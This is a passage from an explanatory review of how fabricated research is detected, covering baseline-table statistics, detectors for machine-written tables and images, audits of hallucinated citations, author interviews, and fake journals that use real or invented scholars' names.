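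At a much stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000, the method flagged 82 of the 5,015 unretracted trials, when chance should have produced about one at most. It also flagged eight of the 72 retracted trials, seven of them by Fujii. An extreme result is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with a table, but most of the retracted trials' tables passed.

The method can't distinguish misconduct from sloppiness, as Retraction Watch (2017) pointed out. A common mistake is to confuse the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary, with the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in their average. In a group of 100 patients, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. If two such groups have average ages of 61 and 62 and a standard deviation of ten years, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. If a paper reports the standard error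 of one year as the standard deviation, the same gap appears to have a probability of less than one in a billion.

Sometimes a suspicious table is accurate but the randomisation went wrong. The *New England Journal of Medicine* used Carlisle's method to choose trials for investigation, and found that the table for PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, had a probability below 1 in 10²¹ under proper randomisation. The investigators had assigned some people to diets by household or clinic instead of individually. The journal retracted the paper and published a corrected version. Carlisle later said it was the only case of false data he had detected that was not explained by deceit.

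Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied the method to 568 trials from every field of medicine, newly listed in a medical database in February 2022. Of these, 149 (26.2%) had extreme values. Groups that were too different were more than twice as common as groups that were too similar. Confusing the two kinds of spread could account for 32 of the 149 extreme trials, which left 20.6% of the sample.

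Klang and Olsson concluded that the excess indicates problems with randomisation. But correlated variables could explain part of it. When they assumed a correlation of 0.2 between all the variables in a trial, the extreme share was 22.9%, and at 0.8 it was 9.2%, slightly less than chance would produce. A correlation of 0.8 is implausibly high for most pairs, such as age and height in adults, so correlation is unlikely to explain all of the excess. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* avoids some of the difficulty by comparing suspect trials with the pattern in many authentic trials, instead of assuming a perfectly even spread.

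Passing statistical checks doesn't prove that a table's data are genuine. One group tested trials from spine journals, found no sign of systematic fraud and told readers they could generally assume the trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* disputes that conclusion, arguing that published numbers can reveal errors and improbable patterns, but only an investigation can establish what caused them.

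### Comparing a table's words with its numbers

GRIM and Carlisle's method need particular kinds of data, such as survey answers or data on randomised patients, which most tables in computer science don't contain. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, looked for a more general sign of fabrication. They collected 1,215 recent human-written papers that reported experiments on language processing, and had language models write 1,173 papers on similar topics, reporting experiments that nobody had run. GPT-4o wrote 976 of the fakes and GPT-5.2 wrote 197.

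Their detector makes two copies of each table. One keeps the title, headings and row labels but replaces every number with a placeholder. The other keeps only the digits. A small language model then measures the perplexity of each copy. If d is the perplexity of the digits minus the perplexity of the words, the table's score is

mismatch = sign(d) × log(1 + |d|).

The words in the fake tables were about as predictable as those in the real ones, because a model can easily copy the usual headings. The digits in the fake tables were less predictable relative to the words. Subtracting one perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) from the other also reduces the effect of an unusual topic, which would otherwise make a genuine table look odd.

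The detector can also use simpler features of the numbers. Fake tables repeated values more often and had more columns that rose or fell steadily and fewer decimal places. In real tables, neighbouring numbers were more likely to be related by arithmetic, as when one column is the difference between two others.

Huang and colleagues tested several versions of the detector on GPT-4o's papers and then, without retraining, on GPT-5.2's. The table shows each version's AUROC.

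| Version of the detector | GPT-4o papers | GPT-5.2 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity measures, simple classifier | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| All features, simple classifier | 0.986 | 0.825 |
| All features, best classifier | 0.987 | 0.883 |

Adding the other features to the simple classifier greatly improved its results on GPT-4o's papers but slightly worsened them on GPT-5.2's. Some of these features probably capture patterns specific to GPT-4o rather than patterns common to invented numbers in general.

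The best version's fall from 0.987 to 0.883 would matter a lot to an editor. At a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5% of human papers, the detector caught 93% of GPT-4o's fakes but only 22% of GPT-5.2's. Three doctoral students in computer science also did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.66 on 50 tables, half of them fake. However, they saw each table without the paper around it, and three volunteers are too few to tell us much about referees.

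The experiment also leaves out real results that a model put into a table and false results that a person invented. Without these, it's hard to know how much the detector responds to fabrication and how much to machine writing. Huang and colleagues recommend the detector only for choosing which papers to check by hand.

### Images

An article on sperm stem cells, published in *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* in February 2024, contained a picture of a rat with impossibly large genitals. The labels included "testtomcels" and "dissilced". Readers shared the picture on social media, and the journal retracted the article within days. The publisher said that a reviewer had raised concerns about the figures and that the authors had not responded.

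Readers didn't need a detector to see that the rat was wrong. The authors had disclosed that they made the figures with Midjourney, an image generator. Because the article reviewed earlier research and reported no experiment of its own, the rat was a ridiculous illustration rather than fabricated data.

A western blot is much harder to judge because it has no anatomy to get wrong and often no labels to misspell. Biologists use this technique to look for a particular protein in a sample. It produces a picture in which dark bands on a pale background are the evidence that the protein was there. The image investigator Elisabeth Bik said in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026) that the photos in a scientific paper "are proof that the experiment happened".

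Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free online detectors on 48 blots made with ChatGPT and 48 real ones from articles published in 2015. Each image showed four bands, and Gosselin repeated the test with every image cropped to the middle two.

| Detector | Fakes caught, four bands | Real blots flagged, four bands | Fakes caught, two bands | Real blots flagged, two bands |
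|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 96% | 46% | 58% | 8% |
| Hive Moderation | 19% | 13% | 4% | 8% |
| Illuminarty | 71% | 58% | 21% | 17% |

The detector Is It AI? was clearly better than guessing, but an editor couldn't rely on it. If one in 200 four-band blots were fake, then among 10,000 blots it would flag 48 of the 50 fakes and about 4,560 real ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Cropping a picture also changed many of the verdicts.

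Recent detectors still miss most fake figures from recent generators. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on nearly 73,000 real scientific figures and 151,000 generated ones, including diagrams and plots of results. The detector that caught the most fakes found only 15% of them and wrongly flagged 11% of the real figures. Another flagged no real figures but caught less than 1% of the fakes. The researchers had made the test harder by matching the sizes of the images and evening out some of the colours, which removed easy clues.

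Training detectors on scientific figures helps them spot fakes, at least from generators they have seen. After training on images from Google's Nano Banana, one detector identified 98% of that generator's figures but only 28% of those from OpenAI's. An earlier study, *Forensic analysis of synthetically generated western blot images*, reported good accuracy with specialised detectors, but on blots from older generators. Taloni, Taloni and colleagues reported in *AI deepfake* (2025) that GPT-4o could also produce near-authentic photographs of the retina.

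Software is much better at finding reused images than AI-generated ones. Bik uses Imagetwin and Proofig, which compare a paper's images with millions of published ones and look for repeated areas within an image. Bik finds them very helpful for detecting reuse but unreliable on AI-generated images. Journals compress images before publication, which removes much of the fine detail a detector could use.

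Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist who also spoke to Times Higher Education, pointed out that software may have sharpened a photograph taken with a camera, or filled in one small area of it. There is no clear answer to whether such a picture is AI-generated. Gu would rather investigate where an image came from, and noted that a photograph edited without AI can also be seriously misleading.

### Asking for the raw data

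The raw data for a blot are the original uncropped images, and for a clinical trial they are a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. These files can reveal far more than the published paper. A typical trial report gives means and standard deviations for about five baseline variables, while the spreadsheet contains thousands of values.

In 2017 Carlisle, an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, began checking every randomised trial submitted to it. At first the journal asked for patient data only when something looked suspicious. From early 2019 it routinely asked for patient data for trials from the seven countries that sent the most manuscripts. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes the results for 526 trials.

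He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) and in only six of the 373 without (2%). Choosing suspicious trials can't explain much of that gap, because the share was almost the same after requests became routine, at 59 of 137 (43%). Most of the problems were also invisible in the baseline tables. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had a combined *p*-value above 0.01, too high to prompt an investigation under the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s rule.

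Carlisle looked for repeated sequences, impossible values and odd patterns in the final digits. One file of 536 rows contained several copied blocks, which he noticed after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. Three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight changed. He discovered this only when he opened the three files together.

Carlisle counted incorrect calculations as false data, along with duplicated rows and copied tables, so the 44% is not a rate of fraud. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its flaws were bad enough to justify retraction, and he put 40 of the 153 in that group. He made these judgements alone, knowing the authors' identities and countries, and acknowledged that this might have biased him. A second reader who didn't have this information would have made the figures more reliable.

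Carlisle also missed some fakes. He spent hours editing one paper before noticing, at its fourth revision, that columns in the spreadsheet contained repeated sequences. The authors said that a medical student, whom the paper didn't name, had made up the data.

Language models may make such files harder to judge. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) followed up on the 2023 demonstration by having GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. They ran 304 checks on the datasets and found signs of fabrication in 103 (34%), including ages that didn't fit the dates and first visits at weekends. They then produced 12 more datasets designed to look authentic. The same number of checks found only 14 signs of fabrication (5%), and four of the 12 datasets passed every check.

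The checks still caught eight of the 12 better fakes. But the researchers tested no genuine datasets, so it isn't clear how many genuine ones would also have failed. Real hospital records contain wrong birth dates and misspelled names, so a genuine file might also show a few of the 14 signs.

Requiring authors to share data also exposes those who have none. In 2020 two papers on Covid-19 relied on patient records from the company Surgisphere. When critics questioned the results, all but one of the authors turned out to have no access to the records, and the journals retracted both papers. Editors would have discovered this before publication if they had asked for the files.

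A deposited data file may be invented, or it may be genuine but support a worthless analysis, as with many of the formulaic papers based on public health surveys. To establish that the patients were real, somebody has to compare the file with records the author doesn't control, such as the hospital's. A journal has no right to see those records, so it depends on the author's employer. *Anaesthesia* had great difficulty getting universities and hospitals to investigate. It had already published the trial with the copied blocks when Carlisle discovered the copying. More than a year after asking the authors' institution to investigate, the journal was still waiting for the result.

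## Checking references, facts and what authors know

A journal can check some parts of a paper against evidence the author doesn't control, though it can't inspect a hospital's patient records. Anyone can look up the works in a reference list or find out whether an event the paper analyses happened. An editor can also call the authors and ask them to explain what they wrote.

### Matching a reference to a database

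A reference usually gives a work's authors, title, journal and year. Many also give a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the work online. A checking program splits the reference into these parts, follows the DOI and searches databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex for the title. It has to tolerate small differences because authors mistype titles. Many programs therefore count the single-character changes that would turn one title into the other. A simple version of the formula is

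similarity = 1 − changes / length of the longer title.

"Deep leaning" is one letter short of "Deep learning", which has 13 characters including the space, so the two are 92% similar. A program that matches titles more than 85% similar would correctly match them. But it would also match "Aspirin for the prevention of stroke in older women" with "Aspirin for the prevention of stroke in older men", which are 96% similar but would be different studies.

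Automated checks often fail to match references to real works, as İlter found in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of research on language models led to no identifiable work. A reader asked how the figures fitted together, and İlter withdrew them in November. The program had read the references from PDF files, where the space after a DOI sometimes disappears, so it looked up some DOIs with the next few words attached. It also mistook scraps of tables for references and found no references in 16 of the surveys.

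For the second audit, İlter took the references from the source files the authors used to typeset their papers, and reviewed the doubtful ones individually. Only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated. The first audit had flagged 939 references, but none of these 13.

Nine of the 13 references combined details of real works with invented ones. One gave the correct identifier of a real paper but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title, so a program that checked only the identifier would have approved it. An automatic comparison of authors' names exposed only two of the nine.

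Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking programs on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic, with faults ranging from a wrong DOI to no trace of the cited work.

| Program | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
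|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

At RefChecker's rate, it would wrongly flag about 20 references in an honest paper with 40. Three documents are too few for reliable rates, but larger projects have also had to discard most of the references they first suspected. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers started with 464 suspect references in computing-education papers and could confirm only 30 as fabricated. An editor therefore has to look up each flagged reference before accusing anybody.

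### How common invented references are

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, reports an audit of 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The audit covered only the 97.1 million references, 77% of the total, that carried an identifying number from PubMed, the main index of medical research. A program looked up each number and compared the record with the reference. If the two disagreed, software and a language model first ruled out formatting errors, and then the program searched four databases for the title. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if its number led to a different work and none of the four databases contained its title.

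They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 of the references they checked. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about four in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277, or about 36 per 10,000.

Three people checked a sample of 500 entries and found that the program was right 91% of the time, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 are mistakes. Topaz and colleagues didn't estimate how many fabricated references they had missed, but the number is probably large. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so they could catch it only if a person or software had attached another work's number to it. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspected that publishers'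 software had often done this, and that the most blatant fakes are among the 23% of references that the audit left out.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a much higher rate by searching for titles instead of numbers. (A "hallucination" is something false that a language model makes up.) They measured the share of references whose titles they couldn't find, then subtracted the share from before ChatGPT to account for ordinary errors and obscure works. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, or about one in 370. That is roughly 20 times the rate that Topaz and colleagues' figures imply for late 2025.

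Zhao's estimate could be too high if authors also began citing more works that databases don't list. For papers on arXiv, Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.39%, while İlter, who reviewed the doubtful references individually, found 0.14% in a small sample from one field. The true rate in biomedicine is probably between the estimates from the two large audits. But both audits show a steep rise, and peer review seems to remove few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and estimated that 85% of the invented references were still there.

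Computer science has the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference.

The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and found 100 fabricated references in just over 50 of them, about 1% (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). GPTZero sells AI-text detectors and the reference checker it used, so it profits from alarming results. It also defines fabrication broadly, counting real works with altered authors or paraphrased titles. But it published all 100 references so that readers could check them, and some are hard to defend. One attributes a real paper to "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another gives its author as "Firstname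 Lastname". One team whose paper was listed replied with the real article they had meant to cite.

*Nature* worked with Grounded AI, another company that sells a checker. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, report that the company's software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, but *Nature*'s own journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They confirmed that 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. The software had wrongly flagged another 22, whose suspect references were genuine, and the journalists couldn't settle the other 13.

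### What an invented reference shows

An invented reference is strong evidence that the authors didn't check their sources, because nobody can have read a work that doesn't exist. It is much weaker evidence that the study is fake, since a researcher may run a real trial and then ask a chatbot to tidy the bibliography.

Cabanac, who helped to name tortured phrases, found such a case when a dentistry paper cited his preprint on them with the wrong title, journal and DOI. The dentistry paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Its co-author Brett Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the entry was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion", and that it didn't affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference.

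Most of the papers in the *Lancet* audit may be similar. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of them had only one or two fabricated references, many of them probably honest mistakes. However, 18 of the 30 references in another paper in the audit seem to be invented. An author could hardly overlook that many, and an editor who finds them has good reason to ask for the data too. Invented references often appear alongside other faults. ArXiv's moderators reject papers for many reasons, and Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in rejected papers as in accepted ones.

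The role of the reference also matters. If a clinical trial's introduction cites an invented paper, an editor can delete the citation without changing the results. But a systematic review, which pools earlier studies to answer a question, uses cited works as its data. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, argue that inventing such a reference amounts to fabricating data. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the *Lancet* audit flagged 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews. An invented reference in a review may still be in the introduction rather than among the pooled studies.

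Some papers with invented references don't report a study. In November 2025 the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published an article criticising the comment website PubPeer. One of its references credits Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, with a 2019 *Nature* article he never wrote. Five of the 17 works it cites don't seem to exist, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025). The DOI for one of them leads to a study of bone death in rabbits' hips.

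The journal's editor in chief, Mohammad Abdollahi, was also the article's last author. He said that checks for plagiarism and AI-generated text had found neither. Those checks don't look up references, so their results gave no reason to trust the references. He also said that two co-authors had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes, and that this had "caused issues".

Authors can repair a faulty reference list without changing the rest of the paper. One author, Atallah, did so and told Retraction Watch that "The article content and all claims remain unchanged." But if the claims stay the same whatever the sources are, the author may not have got them from the sources. A forger can also run a reference checker before submitting and replace whatever it flags. Sokal's references were all real, and so were nearly all of those in a much stranger paper that a history journal received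 in 2026.

### The Ottoman election that never took place

In *The New Age of Academic Fraud*, Koyama (2026) describes handling, as an editor, a paper submitted to *Explorations in Economic History*. The paper was about whether the growth of the textile industry had increased support for the radical left in the Ottoman Empire's constitutional elections of 1918. Koyama says that it looked plausible, with a sensible question and a recognised statistical method. Koyama was about to send it to specialists on the Ottomans, but began to doubt that the empire had held elections or had a constitutional assembly in 1918. The empire had done neither that year.

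Koyama then asked Anthropic's model Claude whether the author had just got the date wrong. Claude pointed out that every statistical analysis adjusted for a district's distance from Petrograd and Moscow and for its share of Slavic speakers. The paper also dated industrial growth from "the emancipation of serfs". Russia had elected a constituent assembly in late 1917, and the paper was really about that election. Claude also found that the Ottoman parties in the paper were invented and that some of the places that supposedly voted had belonged to Greece for years.

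With Claude's help, Koyama found the original, a 2025 article by Castañeda Dower and Markevich on industrialisation and the Russian Revolution. The forger had reworded the text, which might have fooled a plagiarism checker, but had copied the statistical results. A map of the supposed Ottoman districts had coordinates up to 62.5 degrees north, more than 2,000 kilometres beyond modern Turkey.

Since the numbers came from a real study, tests such as GRIM would probably have found nothing wrong with them. Checking the references wouldn't have exposed the paper either. Koyama expected them to be invented, but almost all were real recent papers on unrelated subjects. Claude suggested that the author might be selling citations, though irrelevant references alone don't establish that.

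Koyama caught this fake through knowledge of history. Claude explained it very well, but only after Koyama had asked a pointed question, so the case doesn't show whether Claude would have flagged the paper in a routine review. Editors could easily ask a model whether the events, places and institutions in each submission are real. This would work best in subjects with a public record, since nobody can look up whether 48 unnamed patients visited a clinic.

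### Asking authors about their own papers

In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of the editors in chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), informally picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review. Shah wrote to their authors that an editor would like to talk to them to understand the paper better. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026).

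| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Withdrew the paper | 1 |
| Said they were too busy to talk | 1 |
| Missed the appointment | 1 |
| Couldn't answer basic questions | 3 |
| Explained the main idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Answered everything | 1 |

The basic questions included what problem the paper addressed and what its symbols meant. The three authors who failed them were each the sole author of their paper. Two seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third couldn't find where the paper supported several results announced in its abstract. Two of the three later emailed answers that the detector Pangram rated as 100% AI, so an interview by email would have been a much weaker test.

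TMLR rejected all ten papers. The author who answered everything understood the paper well but had still made a serious mistake in one of its main claims. The author admitted the mistake, so the journal allowed a corrected version.

Shah's sample was small, informal and drawn entirely from papers already marked for rejection, so it can't show how many of TMLR's authors understand their work. Interviews about accepted papers would be needed to tell how often a nervous but honest author would also have struggled. The interviews do support the journal's decision to reject these papers. The method is also slow. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, and TMLR now rejects about 53% of its submissions without review, compared with 6% in 2023.

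*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026), which Shah co-wrote, later tested an automated version of the interview. A language model wrote and marked eight questions about a paper, such as why the authors chose a particular method or when it would fail. Thirty-one researchers had 15 minutes each to answer questions about one of their own papers and about a stranger's paper, which they had received the day before. They averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the strangers' papers. The scores distinguished researchers' own papers from strangers' papers with an AUROC of 0.90.

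Payan and colleagues estimate that, at best, the test would wrongly fail about 20% of real authors. Some researchers got questions that only a co-author could have answered. Others disputed the marking, including one who said their answer was marked wrong under the rubric even though it described something they had devised themselves. Three scored worse on their own paper than on the stranger's.

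The experiment also compared authors with people who had little reason to study the other paper, but someone who had submitted a machine-written paper and expected an exam could spend a week learning it. One participant who prepared for five minutes scored 50.6 on a stranger's paper in a familiar field, and 53.1 on their own. But a participant who had asked an AI program to explain the whole unfamiliar paper scored only 1.3.

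Good answers don't show that a study took place. Payan and colleagues acknowledge that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate evidence. Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian could have explained every detail of the dog-park paper because they had invented it. A poor answer shows that the author can't vouch for the results, but the results may still be correct, since an author may not understand a real experiment that a program designed and ran.

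### Whether AI reviewers fill the gap

In July 2026 TMLR announced that every submission would get an AI-written review alongside the human ones, according to 机器之心. The AI reviewer assesses only whether clear and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims and doesn't recommend a decision. It may well detect a conclusion that goes further than the results, but like a human referee, it has to assume the reported results are real.

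In *BadScientist* (2025), language-model reviewers often scored fabricated papers as acceptable and were little better than chance at telling them from real ones. Human referees at the *BMJ* also did poorly, missing about two thirds of the major errors planted in test papers. Stronger models will probably notice more contradictions, but if a forger has made the text, tables and references agree, a reviewer with only the manuscript cannot tell that the study never happened.

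An AI reviewer is more useful if it can compare the paper with something else. Claude could help find the source of the Ottoman paper because the Russian study was already in print, but a newly invented experiment may have no such source.

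## Fake articles that never pass through a real journal

An editor who cares can catch a fake by questioning its author, but a forger can avoid editors by setting up a journal or posting the article on a site that reviews nothing. The article can still acquire the usual signs of a published paper without anyone reading it. A website that looks like a journal's can give it a volume and issue number. A DOI gives it a permanent link, and anyone with a free account can create one on Zenodo, an archive at the physics laboratory CERN, according to 404 Media. Google Scholar's software may then find the page and list it beside papers from real journals, where other researchers can cite it.

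### Real professors credited with machine-written papers

In September 2024 a colleague asked Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens, for a newsletter item about "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age", a recent paper that he had not written (Dominy, *Identity Theft in Academia*, 2026). The *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* had put his name on it, and it already had three citations. It also had a working DOI (机器之心, *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招*, 2026).

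Spinellis, an expert in extracting data from large archives, downloaded the journal's whole website and published a study of it in 2025. The journal had 220 papers, and some of the supposed authors had died before their papers came out. He examined the 53 articles with the fewest in-text citations and concluded that a machine had probably written at least 48 of them. Articles that cite few sources are more likely to be filler, so the rate among those 53 doesn't apply to the whole journal. But even if every other article was genuine, the 48 would be 22% of the total.

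Spinellis relied partly on a text detector, which could have been wrong about some of the articles, but he didn't need it to know that he hadn't written what the journal published under his name. He concluded that most of the journal's papers carried the names of scholars who knew nothing about them. The stolen names served as advertising to attract other authors, who had apparently paid for papers to add to their publication lists. A minority of the papers reported real research.

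Perlo reported for NBC News in May 2026 that a network of fake journals had published more than a hundred machine-written papers in recent months (*Fake academic journals publish AI-generated papers under real professors' names*). One of the professors falsely named as an author was Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University. A colleague asked him about an odd article in the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, according to an extract in *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (prorevnews, 2026). Dhar hadn't written it, but Google Scholar had already added it to his profile.

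Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, learned from a Google Scholar alert that the *American International Journal of Research and Innovation* had published a paper supposedly by him. Its subject, AI and sustainable development, was close enough to his own work to be believable. Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address, which told him the article was gone. But it was still online under somebody else's name, and two days later it appeared under a third name, as Asaf (2026) reported in *‘AI Slop’ Papers Published Under Prominent Academics’ Names*, an investigation for Times Higher Education. At least two of the three attributions were therefore false, whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

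Said found two sister journals with the same editor in chief and similar graphics. One had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known academics, including the Stanford computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning. All three web addresses dated from 2026, but the sites displayed papers supposedly published years earlier. They also advertised fees, such as $200 for a paper by five or more authors from outside India.

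Some of the journals' supposed staff hadn't agreed to take part either. Kanakaraju Manupati, a researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, was surprised to find his name on the editorial board, according to 机器之心. Jure Leskovec, another Stanford professor, learned of his supposed paper only when a reporter emailed him. Manning had already seen two other fakes under his name, in journals outside this group. One of those journals was the *International Journal of Computer Vision and AI Applications*, whose name resembles that of a leading journal, the *International Journal of Computer Vision*.

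There is much better evidence for the impersonation than for the motive. The three journals didn't answer the reporter's questions. Said worries that a new doctoral student might see his name and think it was safe to submit there. Manning thought this kind of advertising might well work, and the journals' fees make it a plausible motive. But none of these reports shows how many customers the names have attracted.

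The victims' experience also depends on how well known they are. In April 2026 the cardiologist Eric Topol, who has over a million followers on social media, found a paper under his name in the *Journal of Digital Health Implementation*. Within hours of his complaint, the paper, the journal and the publisher had disappeared. But the journal had also listed people as editors without their permission, and Topol's followers took them for accomplices. One of those listed, the health scientist Zarnie Khadjesari, had to defend herself in public and called the experience "exhausting and emotional".

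Impersonators sometimes approach real venues as well. The Scientist's *Impersonation Scandals Shake Academic Publishing* describes how somebody submitted a genuine paper by a researcher named Karlinsky to a conference, using an email address that looked like his. Karlinsky found out only because the organisers replied to the university address printed in the paper. The submission correctly named him as the author, and he had no idea what the impersonator wanted.

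Nathaniel Gore of JMIR Publications, which published Dominy's article, is building a registry that links verified researchers to their employers and their work. It could help an honest publisher check who submitted a manuscript. It would do less against a journal that steals names itself, unless the indexes also used the registry to decide what to list.

### People who never existed

A journal can avoid complaints from real professors by naming invented ones. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, traced two names that keep appearing in machine-written documents, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. They asked each of nine versions of Anthropic's Claude for a fictional expert 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, answered with Elena Vasquez about two thirds of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named its expert Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers.

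Models repeat names because they choose each word according to its probability. A chatbot normally has no record of what it told other users, so when thousands of people ask for a fictional scientist, it starts from nearly the same probabilities each time and the most likely name keeps coming up. Some names may be likely because they were common in the training text. Brzozowski and Chung cite a count of science-fiction book descriptions in which "Dr. Thorne" occurred 204 times across 26 books. Later training may also narrow the choice.

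The first name becomes part of the context, so it also affects the second. Brzozowski and Chung tested this with 30 requests for a pair of experts. The last column of the table shows how often both names would appear together if the model generated them independently, which is the product of the first two percentages.

| Version of Claude | Elena Vasquez | Marcus Chen | Both | Both, if independent |
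|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 60% | 30% | 23% | 18% |
| Opus 4 | 37% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Opus 4.1 | 23% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4 produced the pair most often, but mainly because it used both names often. With only 30 answers, the gap between 23% and 18% could easily be chance. The two Opus versions are better evidence that using one name makes the other more likely, since the pair appeared at least twice as often as expected.

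The names became rarer in later versions, and Brzozowski and Chung think Anthropic suppressed them deliberately. If so, a name could help date a text. Brzozowski told 404 Media that this may not work for long, because every company's newer models are learning from web pages full of these names. Real people are also called Elena Vasquez, so the name alone doesn't prove that an author is invented. In the cases they describe, Brzozowski and Chung looked for a person of that name in the stated field at the stated institution and found none.

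They then searched Zenodo for two journal titles that had appeared beside the invented names, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Neither title is in Crossref, the main registry of journal articles. The search found 1,655 records with Zenodo DOIs and publication dates between 2020 and 2023. Zenodo registers its DOIs with DataCite, whose timestamps users can't alter. These timestamps show that nearly all the DOIs were registered in March and April 2026.

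Brzozowski and Chung call this proof of backdating. The gap between the dates isn't enough by itself, since an honest author may deposit an old paper years later under its original date. But honest authors usually link to the original publication, and none of these records did. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. Claude favoured that name in 2025, so it is suspicious on so many papers supposedly written before then. It's less certain that every author in the collection is invented, because more than 95% of the records don't list her.

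Both titles also have websites that offer articles as PDFs and present their ISSNs, the eight-digit numbers that identify journals, as genuine. One of these numbers belongs to *Functional Materials*, a real Chinese journal. Using a real journal's identity in this way is called hijacking, and it can fool an author who looks up the number and finds a respectable title. The DOIs on the websites did not work, but the ones from Zenodo do.

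The invented names have also spread on ResearchGate, a social network where researchers share papers. Brzozowski and Chung counted pages on which surnames from their list of those that models often generate appeared together, and compared them with ordinary surnames such as Weber and Ramirez. The count for ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11 pages a month from 2024 to 2026. The count for the listed surnames began to rise in December 2025 and reached 62 pages in April 2026. Because the ordinary surnames showed no similar rise, the increase is unlikely to be due to ResearchGate growing or Google finding more of its pages.

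However, Semantic Scholar, a large academic search engine, had listed none of the 1,655 Zenodo records by May 2026. Brzozowski and Chung also say that the fakes didn't yet appear in the lists of works citing real papers. Anyone who collects DOI records automatically could import them, but so far any damage to the literature from this batch is only potential.

### What Google Scholar lists

Google Scholar collects papers automatically, much as Google's ordinary search engine collects web pages. A page has to meet technical standards, but nobody checks whether a journal reviewed the paper, and users can't limit a search to peer-reviewed work. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (Haider et al., 2024) was an early attempt to measure the fabricated papers that get in as a result.

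Researchers searched for two phrases that ChatGPT often used, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data", and found 227 papers. They read the papers together to decide which were written with undisclosed help from ChatGPT, and judged 139 (61%) to be suspect.

| Where the paper appeared | Suspect papers |
|---|---|
| Journals outside the main indexes | 89 |
| Journals in the main indexes | 19 |
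| Student papers in university databases | 19 |
| Working papers, mostly preprints | 12 |

Thirty-two of the papers concerned computing, 27 the environment and 20 health, while the other 60 covered various subjects. Many also appeared at several web addresses. The 20 health papers had copies at 46 others, so retracting them from the original journal would leave most copies untouched.

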